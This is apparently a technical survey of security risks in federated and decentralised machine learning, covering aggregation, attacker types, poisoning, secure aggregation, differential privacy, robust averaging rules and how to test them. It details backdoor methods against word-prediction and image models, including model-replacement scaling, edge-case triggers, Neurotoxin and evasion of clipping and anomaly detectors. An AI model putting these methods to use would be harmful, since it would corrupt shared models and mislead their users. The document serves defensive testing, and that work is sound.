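# Security risks of federated and decentralised machine learning, and how to test for them

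## How federated training works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, whereas ordinary training gathers the data in one place. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into the shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method and its name with phones in mind, because the messages people type and the photos they take are often too private or too large to upload. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list later uses: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for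 Apple's Siri, fraud detection across several banks, and models that hospitals trained on their separate medical records. Decentralised training is a looser term that also covers systems with no central server and systems whose participants contribute computers rather than private data.

All of these arrangements are vulnerable because whoever combines the updates has to accept them from machines that somebody else controls, without seeing how the clients produced them.

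### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients from those available (a phone usually counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends each of them the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the global model. In symbols:

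G_t = G_{t-1} + Σ w_i Δ_i

Here G_{t-1} is the global model before round t, Δ_i is the update from client i, and w_i is that client's share of all the training examples in the round. This is the aggregation rule of federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed.

Take a model with a single parameter, which stands at 2.00, and three clients.

| Client | Training examples | Weight w | Update Δ | w × Δ |
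|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to +0.04, so the parameter becomes 2.04. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each.

This arithmetic doesn't protect the result from a dishonest client. If the owner of client A wants the parameter at 5.00 and guesses that the updates from B and C will roughly cancel out, they can send an update of +30, which adds 3 to the parameter because client A's weight is 0.1. Scaling up an update to overwrite the global model is called model replacement. The owner could also leave the update at +0.4 and claim 9,100 examples instead of 100. Client A's weight then rises to 0.91 and the parameter goes to about 2.36. The server can't count the examples itself because it doesn't have the clients' data.

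Clients normally make several passes over their data before sending an update. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every training step. The extra passes also let honest clients' updates diverge, because people type different things and hospitals see different patients. These differences in data, called heterogeneity, make attacks harder to detect, since an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest user who writes in two languages.

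### Four kinds of federation

| Kind | Participants | Who gets in | Who combines the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-device | A million to ten billion phones or sensors, with 50 to 5,000 in a round | Any device that runs the app and meets the conditions; the server samples among them | The server |
| Cross-silo | 2 to about 100 organisations, most of them in every round | Named partners, by agreement | Usually a server |
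| Serverless (peer-to-peer) | From a few organisations to a large network of devices | Whoever the organiser or the existing peers accept | Each client, by averaging with its neighbours |
| Permissionless | About 17 in an average round of Covenant-72B, at least 70 over the whole run | Anyone with the required hardware | Every participant, using updates that a validator has selected |

The figures for the first two kinds come from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers at Google and about two dozen other institutions. Participation can be more uneven than these ranges suggest. When Google trained a Japanese model for Gboard over 38 days, Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million available phones, of which only 8.5 million contributed. Each of the 3,000 rounds used 6,500 phones. Phones that were available more often,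 or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be selected. An attacker's emulated phones, which can appear to be charging all the time, would presumably be selected more often too.

In a serverless network, each client keeps its own version of the model and averages it with those of its neighbours. There is no single global model during training, but the versions gradually converge. Somebody still has to choose the model and the settings, so clients still need some trust in a central party.

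Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, is an example of permissionless training. Participants trained it over ordinary internet connections without anyone approving them by name (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). To join, a participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants worked on text the system assigned them, so they had no private data to protect, but they could still send back anything they liked.

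### Who can attack, and with what

A compromised client is a real participant that an attacker has taken over, or whose data the attacker can alter. Someone with full control of a phone can read the training program and every global model the server sends to the phone, and can send back any numbers as its update. How useful this access is depends on the federation. A server choosing from hundreds of millions of phones may never pick the same one twice. A hospital in a federation of ten contributes to every round, so an attacker inside it can watch how the model changes and adjust the attack.

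A fake client is an invention of the attacker, such as an emulated phone with no user behind it. It sees and sends what a compromised client does, but copies come cheap and can coordinate. The security literature calls this a sybil attack. The usual way of spotting a fake account, looking at what it contains, is closed to a server that cannot look at client data. (How large a share of a real federation anyone could reach, by either route, is a matter of dispute.)

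Whoever runs the server, or breaks into it, has a much wider view and can inspect every client's updates in every round unless cryptography hides them. The operator also chooses who takes part, and can tamper with the averaging or with the model and program sent to clients. Updates can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues noted at the outset that, for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a person has typed. Avent and colleagues describe cases in which the previous model and one update are enough to infer a training example. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) says in its background section that updates do not reflect private or personal information, which is wrong as a general statement.

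Google has recently changed this part of the system. In the older design, according to Daly and colleagues, a phone's owner could with substantial effort inspect the software on the phone, but could not verify what the server ran. In the new design, already in production for Gboard, phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training data and upload it, and the training happens inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a server's processor that the server's operator cannot look into. A public log lists the programs that may process the data, so outsiders can check them. A hostile phone can now send only bad data, because it no longer computes the update. However, the secrecy of the raw data now depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known limitations. In 2019 Avent and colleagues, who included two of Daly's co-authors,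 had called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred" to sending updates, since a hardware failure would then expose much more.

A participant who follows the rules can still try to learn from the others' updates. Each participant sees the global model before and after a round, and the difference is the weighted sum of everyone's updates. If there are only two participants, either can subtract its own contribution to find the other's. In a network without a central server, neighbours receive each other's models directly. In Covenant-72B, all participants could read every update in shared storage, so they could also copy someone else's update and submit it as their own. The system therefore marked down any participant whose update improved the model more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant.

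A validator scores or checks contributions before they count. In a permissionless system, it has much of the power that a server has elsewhere. Its operator can read the submitted updates, exclude honest participants and approve an accomplice's updates. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) points out that a validator can also avoid the work of scoring by misreporting the results, and proposes that validators who do this lose a deposit. Even honest validators may be unable to check every contribution. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier, smaller run of the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, in which each round averaged updates from fifteen participants but the validators could evaluate and compare only five.

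The software supplier writes the training program or the platform underneath it, and can do harm without being present during training. Malicious code can send out whatever the host machine can read, and one altered release changes what every client computes. Suppliers also decide which defences the software offers. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen federated platforms and simulators and lists a defence against malicious updates for three of them.

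### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can corrupt the model by tampering with a client's training data or with the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data, but the client's software runs as intended. For example, someone might swap the labels in a client's photo collection so that the model learns to call cats dogs. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and sends a crafted update, like the +30 from client A. Model poisoning can do at least as much damage, because the attacker can directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. Avent and colleagues suspected that it can do strictly more, but knew of no proof. However, data poisoning needs less access, so an attacker may be able to reach many more clients that way.

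The attacker also chooses what the corruption is for. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. For example, a group of clients could send random numbers every round until the global model stops improving. Papers often call this a Byzantine attack, a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model recognises ordinary cars but classifies green cars with the mark as "bird". Some backdoors need no mark, and the model misclassifies every green car. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggering inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

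### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all that averaging requires, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observed. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example above, each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples, giving 40, −60 and 60. If A and B agree on 500, A and C on 200, and B and C on 350, then A sends 740, B sends −910 and C sends 210. These numbers look random but add up to 40, and 40 divided by 1,000 examples is the same +0.04 as before. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the standard protocol still works if a third of the devices drop out midway, and stays secure against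 an attacker who watches the whole server and controls up to a third of the devices. Its overhead grows with the square of the number of users, so Google's production system ran it in separate groups of at most hundreds, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). The random numbers hide a malicious +30 just as well as an honest +0.4, which *CQSA* (2026) identifies as a limit on detecting attackers. This also hampers most robust aggregation rules, which compare individual updates to limit the effect of bad ones.

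Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one client's data can change the result. A randomised training procedure M satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible outcomes, and for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ by everything one client holds,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether a given client took part. The usual method is to clip every update to a maximum size and add random noise to the total. Clipping also weakens attacks. With a cap of 0.5, client A's +30 shrinks to +0.5 and moves the parameter by 0.05 instead of 3. This protection weakens quickly as the attacker gains more clients, and Avent and colleagues cite backdoors built from rare inputs that got past it. Under secure aggregation the server cannot clip updates itself, so clients would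 have to prove that they had clipped them, and doing this efficiently was still a research problem when Avent and colleagues wrote. Noise tends to reduce accuracy, though the loss can be modest. In a live Gboard trial with 3.5 million phones in each group, Daly and colleagues cut the privacy budget (the permitted leakage) to a third of its former level without slowing people's typing.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

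Adversarial testing means attacking a system with the goals and access of a specified attacker and measuring how far the attack succeeds. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that includes attacks on federated learning, so testers at least have a common vocabulary. Testers may be tempted to take a shortcut and attack only the finished model.

A backdoored model can pass that kind of test because it behaves normally on everything except the attacker's chosen inputs, and the tester doesn't know what those are. Avent and colleagues warn that even accuracy measured separately on each client's data may not reveal a backdoor. The tools that might find one require access to the training data, clean data that resembles it, or full control of the training, and a federation may not offer any of these. Monitoring the updates can also fail. The survey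 cites an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server.

The finished model also doesn't show who made it. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the work of 16.9 was used. Lidin and colleagues explain that the total of 70 participants is a minimum because an identity on the network can change owners. An attacker can join such a run, poison a few rounds and leave, and the damage may then fade or persist. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of an attack was unstable under realistic conditions, and concluded that success in the final round isn't enough to judge security. A tester therefore has to inject the attack during training and track both its effect and any loss of ordinary accuracy from round to round.

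Some attacks do not change the global model. For example, the server's operator could copy the updates and reconstruct people's messages from them. To find this weakness, a tester has to take the operator's place during training and attempt the same reconstruction.

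## A backdoor planted in a word-prediction model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used a single client in a single round to plant a backdoor in a word-prediction model. The model then suggested "delicious" to anyone who typed "pasta from Astoria is", while its predictions for other text were as accurate as before. With the same method, an attacker could make a keyboard complete "search online using" with the name of a particular search engine. The user triggers the backdoor by typing an ordinary sentence, so the input does not reveal it.

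The paper set off a dispute about whether simple defences are enough. Researchers at Google and Cornell argued in 2019 that they largely are, and a group in Wisconsin and Korea disagreed in 2020. By 2022 the debate had shifted to how long a backdoor lasts. A 2025 benchmark has since rerun many of the attacks and defences under common conditions.

### A keyboard model and an image classifier

To simulate a phone keyboard, Bagdasaryan and colleagues took public Reddit posts from November 2017 and treated each of 83,293 users as a client. The server picked 100 clients at random in each round. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, with 10 million parameters. On the attacker's client, the researchers replaced the end of each stretch of text with the trigger sentence and the chosen word, then trained the model only to predict that last word. Because this goal was so narrow,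 the rest of the model hardly changed.

The image task used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, split among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training pictures of these cars. The researchers held back three pictures for each backdoor and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them, so the image results depend on very few photographs.

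### How scaling cancels the averaging

In model replacement, the attacker scales up its update to cancel the averaging, as client A did with +30. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out the scaling factor for a version of federated averaging that gives every client the same weight:

G_t = G_{t-1} + (η/n) Σ Δ_i

The sum runs over the clients in the round, n is the number of clients in the whole federation, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in one round. The attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants the new global model G_t to equal it. Putting X on the left and solving for the attacker's own update Δ_a gives

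Δ_a = (n/η)(X − G_{t-1}) − Σ Δ_i (over the honest clients).

The attacker can't see the honest updates. But once the model is close to its final state, they point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero and send

Δ_a ≈ (n/η)(X − G_{t-1}).

In the word-prediction task, n was about 80,000 and η was 800, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. Suppose one parameter is 2.00, the attacker wants to change it to 5.00, and the other 99 updates add up to +0.6.

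| Attacker sends | Server computes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| +3, unscaled | 2.00 + 0.01 × (3 + 0.6) | 2.036 |
| +300, scaled by 100 | 2.00 + 0.01 × (300 + 0.6) | 5.006 |

The factor was also 100 in the image task (n = 100, η = 1), although only ten clients took part in each round. The server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of those clients' models, so the attacker had to compensate for this as well as for the averaging. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each round and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model. Factors below 100 don't replace the model completely, but in the word task they still gave high backdoor accuracy.

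### One round and many rounds

After one attack in one round, the word model completed the trigger sentence with the attacker's word almost 100% of the time. The image model gave the attacker's false "bird" label just as reliably. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Poisoning the data without scaling the update did not plant a backdoor in one round. The researchers also put ten trigger sentences into a single update. The model predicted the attacker's word for each of them at least 90% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

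An attacker with several clients gets more chances to take part. In the image task, controlling 1% of clients and using model replacement worked as well as controlling 20% and using data poisoning. In the word task, 8 clients out of 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning would need far more clients to match this, though the paper gives two different figures, 400 in its introduction and 2,000 (2.5% of clients) in its results.

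The green-car backdoor then faded sooner than the striped-wall one, probably because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars. Even a poor word-prediction backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, the honest updates are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite the attacker's changes.

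A scaled update is conspicuous, at least to a server that can see individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second training goal:

loss = α × (error on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks)

The second term can be whatever the server's detector measures, such as distance from the current global model. With a smaller α, the attacker gives up some backdoor accuracy to make the submitted model look more normal.

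### Norm clipping and noise

The obvious defence is clipping, here called norm clipping because the cap M applies to an update's length across all parameters (its norm, ‖Δ‖):

Δ → Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with added noise on the word model, with 1,000 clients in a round. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of those clients, although five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates larger than the cap of 15. Caps low enough and noise heavy enough to stop the attack also seriously damaged ordinary predictions.

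*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion on a different task. The researchers trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 particular writers as 1s. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same digits, which could undo some of the damage. The attacker knew the cap and could train within it.

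In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so a cap of 3 affected few honest clients. To survive averaging among 30 clients, the attacker had to scale up its update by about 30, so under this cap its backdoored model could differ from the current one by a norm of only 0.1. The cap stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. A cap of 5 stopped it only when combined with a little random noise. This combination is called "weak differential privacy" because the noise was far too weak to give a useful privacy guarantee. The attacks also became less effective when the attacker held under 1% of the clients.

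Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a cleverer attacker might do better under the same cap, and they had no general recipe for choosing the cap or the noise. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the handwriting experiment and got a similar result, with clipping and noise cutting backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit text, however, clipping alone left three backdoors with 60% to 70% accuracy. On a set of tweets, clipping left backdoor accuracy at 43%, and adding noise lowered it only to 35%.

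### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors on inputs that honest clients almost never have, and called them edge-case backdoors. A set of examples is a p-edge-case set if each input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p under the data's usual distribution, for some small p above zero. The inputs are natural, and a model without the backdoor would usually get them right. But few honest clients hold any, so later training does little to correct the backdoor.

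Their examples were quite specific:

| Task | Clients (per round) | Rare input | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| Tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit text | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | An insulting next word |

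A fifth task used photographs of people in certain ethnic dress. The attacker needed to control about 0.5% to 1% of all clients. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model during training, so the update never exceeded the server's cap. This version got past norm clipping, weak noise and three robust aggregation rules on the image and tweet tasks, with one attack every ten rounds. An attacker who could only change the training data also got past clipping, apparently by adding a little of the backdoor in each round it joined. Stronger noise suppressed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

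A theorem in the paper helps explain why a cap on update size is a weak barrier here. Suppose small changes to k inputs, each of size at most ε, would be enough to fool the model. Then, under some technical conditions, someone can plant a backdoor on the original k inputs by changing the weights W of one layer to W′, where

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√k / ρ

and ρ measures how distinct the inputs look to that layer. With few inputs, the required change can be small. (The theorem shows only that such weights exist. An attacker still has to get them through the averaging.) The 2018 paper had already found something similar in practice. Changing the trigger from "pasta from Astoria is" to "pasta from Astoria tastes" put a much rarer word before "delicious", and the norm of the update the attacker needed fell from 53.3 to 26.7.

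The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold the targeted inputs, but Wang and colleagues mostly did not. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients 90% of the rare examples with correct labels, the backdoor became much weaker, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half. In the same model, clipping can therefore be adequate against a backdoor on common inputs but fail against one on rare inputs.

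### Neurotoxin and the life of a backdoor

An attacker who controls few clients takes part in few training rounds, and honest training normally continues afterwards. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) aimed to make backdoors survive this later training. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it keeps working on more than 50% of triggering inputs after the attacker last takes part.

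Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the parameters that carry them. If honest training pushes one parameter back by 0.2 per round and another by 0.001, an attacker's change of 1.0 is gone after 5 rounds in the first and after 1,000 in the second. Most of the change in a typical round falls on a small fraction of the parameters. The attacker therefore identifies the parameters that changed most in the global model during the previous round (the top 1% in one image experiment) and trains the backdoor into the rest. This adds one line of code to an existing attack. Excluding too many parameters weakens the attack because too few remain to carry the backdoor.

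The main experiments used 8,000 Reddit clients, ten per round, and the server applied norm clipping. The attacker controlled one client in each of 40 to 80 rounds. In one run, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while the Neurotoxin version's stayed above it for 67. The difference was greatest for the hardest trigger, a single common word for a skin colour, after which the model suggested a racist sentence one word at a time. That backdoor lasted 32 rounds without Neurotoxin and 122 with it. Weak noise made both kinds of backdoor fade sooner. In another run, it reduced the ordinary backdoor's duration from 17 rounds to 13 and the Neurotoxin version's from 70 to 41. The proportional drop was larger with Neurotoxin because noise also disturbs the parameters that honest clients leave alone.

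Later tests of Neurotoxin have been less favourable. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that its advantage depended on whether the attacker's clients shared the same training data. When their data differs, each client avoids different parameters, so their combined changes spread into parameters that honest clients use. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that their adaptation of Neurotoxin did no better than a plain attacker. They warn that their adaptation may be weaker than a well-tuned original, partly because they estimated the direction of honest clients' updates from the previous global update, although the published description of Neurotoxin does this too.

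### What BackFed found under common conditions

By 2025 the results were hard to compare because papers split the data differently and put the attacker in one round, in every tenth round, or in every round for a while. Dao and colleagues also report that most attack code mistakenly added the trigger after preprocessing the image, which a real attacker holding up a picture could not do. One attack used pixel values outside the valid range, and its success dropped considerably when they fixed this.

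BackFed puts 14 attacks and 17 defences into one framework. In the main image experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of all clients, and the server selected them at random like any others. The attacks began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The researchers also tested a one-round attack in which all the attacker's clients took part at once and scaled their updates. The table shows average attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

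| Attack | Data | No defence | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled, fixed pixel pattern | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| One round, scaled, fixed pixel pattern | Handwriting | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, unscaled, fixed pixel pattern | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled, fixed pixel pattern | Handwriting | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled, rare inputs | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 46.8% |
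| Repeated, unscaled, rare inputs | Handwriting | 91.6% | 93.8% |

Clipping stops the one-round replacement from 2018, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who sends normal-sized updates over many rounds, whether or not the inputs are rare. The 10% share is high for an attacker, though, and Sun and colleagues had tested at most 3.3%.

Dao and colleagues also reran the pasta backdoor on the Reddit word model, this time with "tastes" in the trigger, using model replacement for 200 rounds. Attack success stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds after it ended. This confirms that the backdoor can last in a word model, but not that 8 clients are enough, since 10% of the Reddit clients is more than 8,000.

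The strongest attack in the benchmark, IBA, trains a generator to produce trigger patterns that suit the current global model. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% with no defence and stayed at 100% under all but one of the robust aggregation rules. Poisoning accounts for only part of this success, because the patterns already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any updates.

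The exception was a rule called robust learning rate, which can reverse the change to a parameter depending on whether clients agree on its direction. On the handwriting task, it cut the success rate of the rare-input backdoor from 91.6% to zero. But a classifier trained from scratch under this rule reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

A server can also set a time limit and discard updates that arrive late. Dao and colleagues suggest that this could hamper IBA, because its clients keep training the generator until the patterns work well enough on their own data. BackFed lets testers set such a limit, but the paper reports no attack run under one. The timings it gives are for the server, which took 0.35 seconds with plain averaging and 0.58 with the slowest robust rule. A limit would probably not have stopped the 2018 attack. Each extra pass over the attacker's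 data took 0.1 seconds for words and 0.2 for images, though on a server with graphics chips. An attacker who emulates phones on a fast computer could also finish well before an honest phone.

### What to measure besides ordinary accuracy

A tester has to keep measuring a backdoor after the attacker stops sending updates. Success measured during the attack shows what a continuing attack can do, but it is weak evidence of whether the backdoor will survive until release. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors that several clients planted together, and twelve reported no period of purely honest training after the attack.

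A single lifespan figure can also mislead. In BackFed's handwriting experiment without a defence, the rare-input backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack, compared with 48 for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, the rare-input backdoor has a recorded lifespan of zero, but it still worked on nearly half of its inputs when the attack ended, just under the threshold, so it is better to publish the success rate for each round. Dao and colleagues found that a backdoor takes hold and fades faster when the server learning rate is high, so a test should use the real system's server settings.

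Testers also need to count the poisoned updates that enter the average. Lian and colleagues showed that an earlier comparison had injected a trigger split among four clients four times, but a whole trigger given to one client only once. The backdoor from the split trigger had seemed to last longer. When a single attacker injected the whole trigger four times, the backdoor came within 6.1 percentage points of one planted by four attackers with the whole trigger.

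Rare inputs need separate tests, on more than one kind of data. Lian and colleagues tried clipping with mild noise against the same type of pixel-pattern backdoor on three image collections. The attack succeeded 0.4% of the time on handwritten digits, 66% on pictures of clothing and 71% on CIFAR-10. A team that tested only on digits would have concluded that the defence worked. For each backdoor, a tester can vary how many honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the triggering input, as Wang and colleagues did. The tester should also record how often the trigger works before any poisoning begins.

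The tester should also check how well the model handles rare inputs that nobody has attacked, because a defence may keep out honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline, and ran Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Krum rejected both the attacker and the honest client, and the finished model was bad at recognising WOW's planes.

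## Robust averaging rules against attackers who know them

Krum, which rejected the update from the honest client with Icelandic planes, is one of several robust aggregation rules that can replace the plain average. These rules exist because a single client can set an average to any value, as in model replacement. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single client can do the same to any rule that adds up updates with fixed weights.

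Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 to one parameter. The first four clients are honest, and the mean of their changes is 1.0. Including the fifth raises the mean to 20.8.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median is the middle value in sorted order, here 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.03. Neither result would change if the attacker sent a million instead of 100. Both rules handle each parameter separately, so the combined update may be one that no client sent.

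Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much error remains. If n clients hold k examples each and a share α of them are attackers, the error of the trimmed mean is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

α/√k + 1/√(nk).

Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first, so at a fixed attacker share, only more data per client reduces the damage. The median has an extra error term of 1/k but needs weaker assumptions. Both results assume that the honest values for each parameter are reasonably well behaved. Without that assumption, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 in the worst case.

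Krum compares whole updates. The server must assume that some number f of the n clients are attackers. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The update with the lowest total becomes the result. With five clients and f = 1, each total includes the distances to two neighbours.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
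| A | 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| E | 100 | 9,781 and 9,801 | 19,582 |

B and C tie, and either gives 1.0. Krum ignores distant updates because a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, fails against two attackers. If a sixth client joins the attack and sends 20.8, its update equals the average of all six. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the simpler rule picks that update.

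Two later rules build on Krum. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of the group. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 clients.

### What Krum's guarantee covers

Blanchard and colleagues proved that, on average, Krum's choice still points roughly the right way. If g is the true gradient (the direction in which the model's error changes fastest), then

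⟨E[Krum], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ) ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle θ below 90 degrees. The proof lets the attackers collude and see every honest update. It even allows for Krum choosing an attacker's update, because an update can only win by being close to honest ones.

The theorem needs 2f + 2 < n, so attackers must be a little short of half. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on g. In a federation, this would mean that all clients have the same kind of data. Finally, the honest updates can't be too noisy:

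η √d σ < ‖g‖

Here √d σ is the typical length of the noise in one honest update, and η depends on n and f. η is about 4.2 with one attacker among five clients and about 23.5 with 12 among 51. In the second case, the noise has to stay below roughly 4% of the gradient's length. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, but the gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the error is almost flat. They note that attackers can exploit the noise inside that region to bias Krum's choice. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors, and a model in a flat region can still be inaccurate.

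*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly modified Krum without assuming that clients have the same data. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where

κ = 6 (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

With 50 clients, κ is 8 if 10 are attackers and 78 if 24 are. The bound is loose when honest clients disagree, so an attacker can distort the average more.

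### A Little Is Enough

The early defences assumed that a harmful update would look extreme. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, instead had all the attackers send the same slightly shifted update. For each parameter, they estimate the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ, and send

μ + zσ

or the same distance below the mean. To choose z, they count how many honest clients would have to lie further out than they do for the attackers' value to become the median:

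s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

They then take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, s is 2, the threshold is 0.96 and z is 1.75. Two honest clients will probably be more than 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, and together with the attackers they make a majority. The attackers don't need to see anyone else's updates. If all clients have similar data, the attackers can estimate μ and σ by training normally on their own.

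The same update can defeat Krum because the model has so many parameters. Every honest update differs from the honest mean by about σ in each of a million parameters, in random directions. At z = 1, the attackers' update is as close to an honest update as two honest updates are to each other. Because the attackers send identical copies, each copy has neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its score.

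Baruch and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 51 clients and evenly divided data. The first results column shows the proportion of accuracy lost under an untargeted attack with 20% attackers and z = 1. The second is for a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the picture, with 24% attackers and z = 0.2.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
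| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best in both columns because honest clients diluted the attack, though the classifier was weak even without an attack, at 59.6% accuracy. Plain averaging is still unsafe, since the backdoor worked 100% of the time in another run, on handwritten digits with larger changes.

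### Min-Max, inner-product manipulation and the Fang attack

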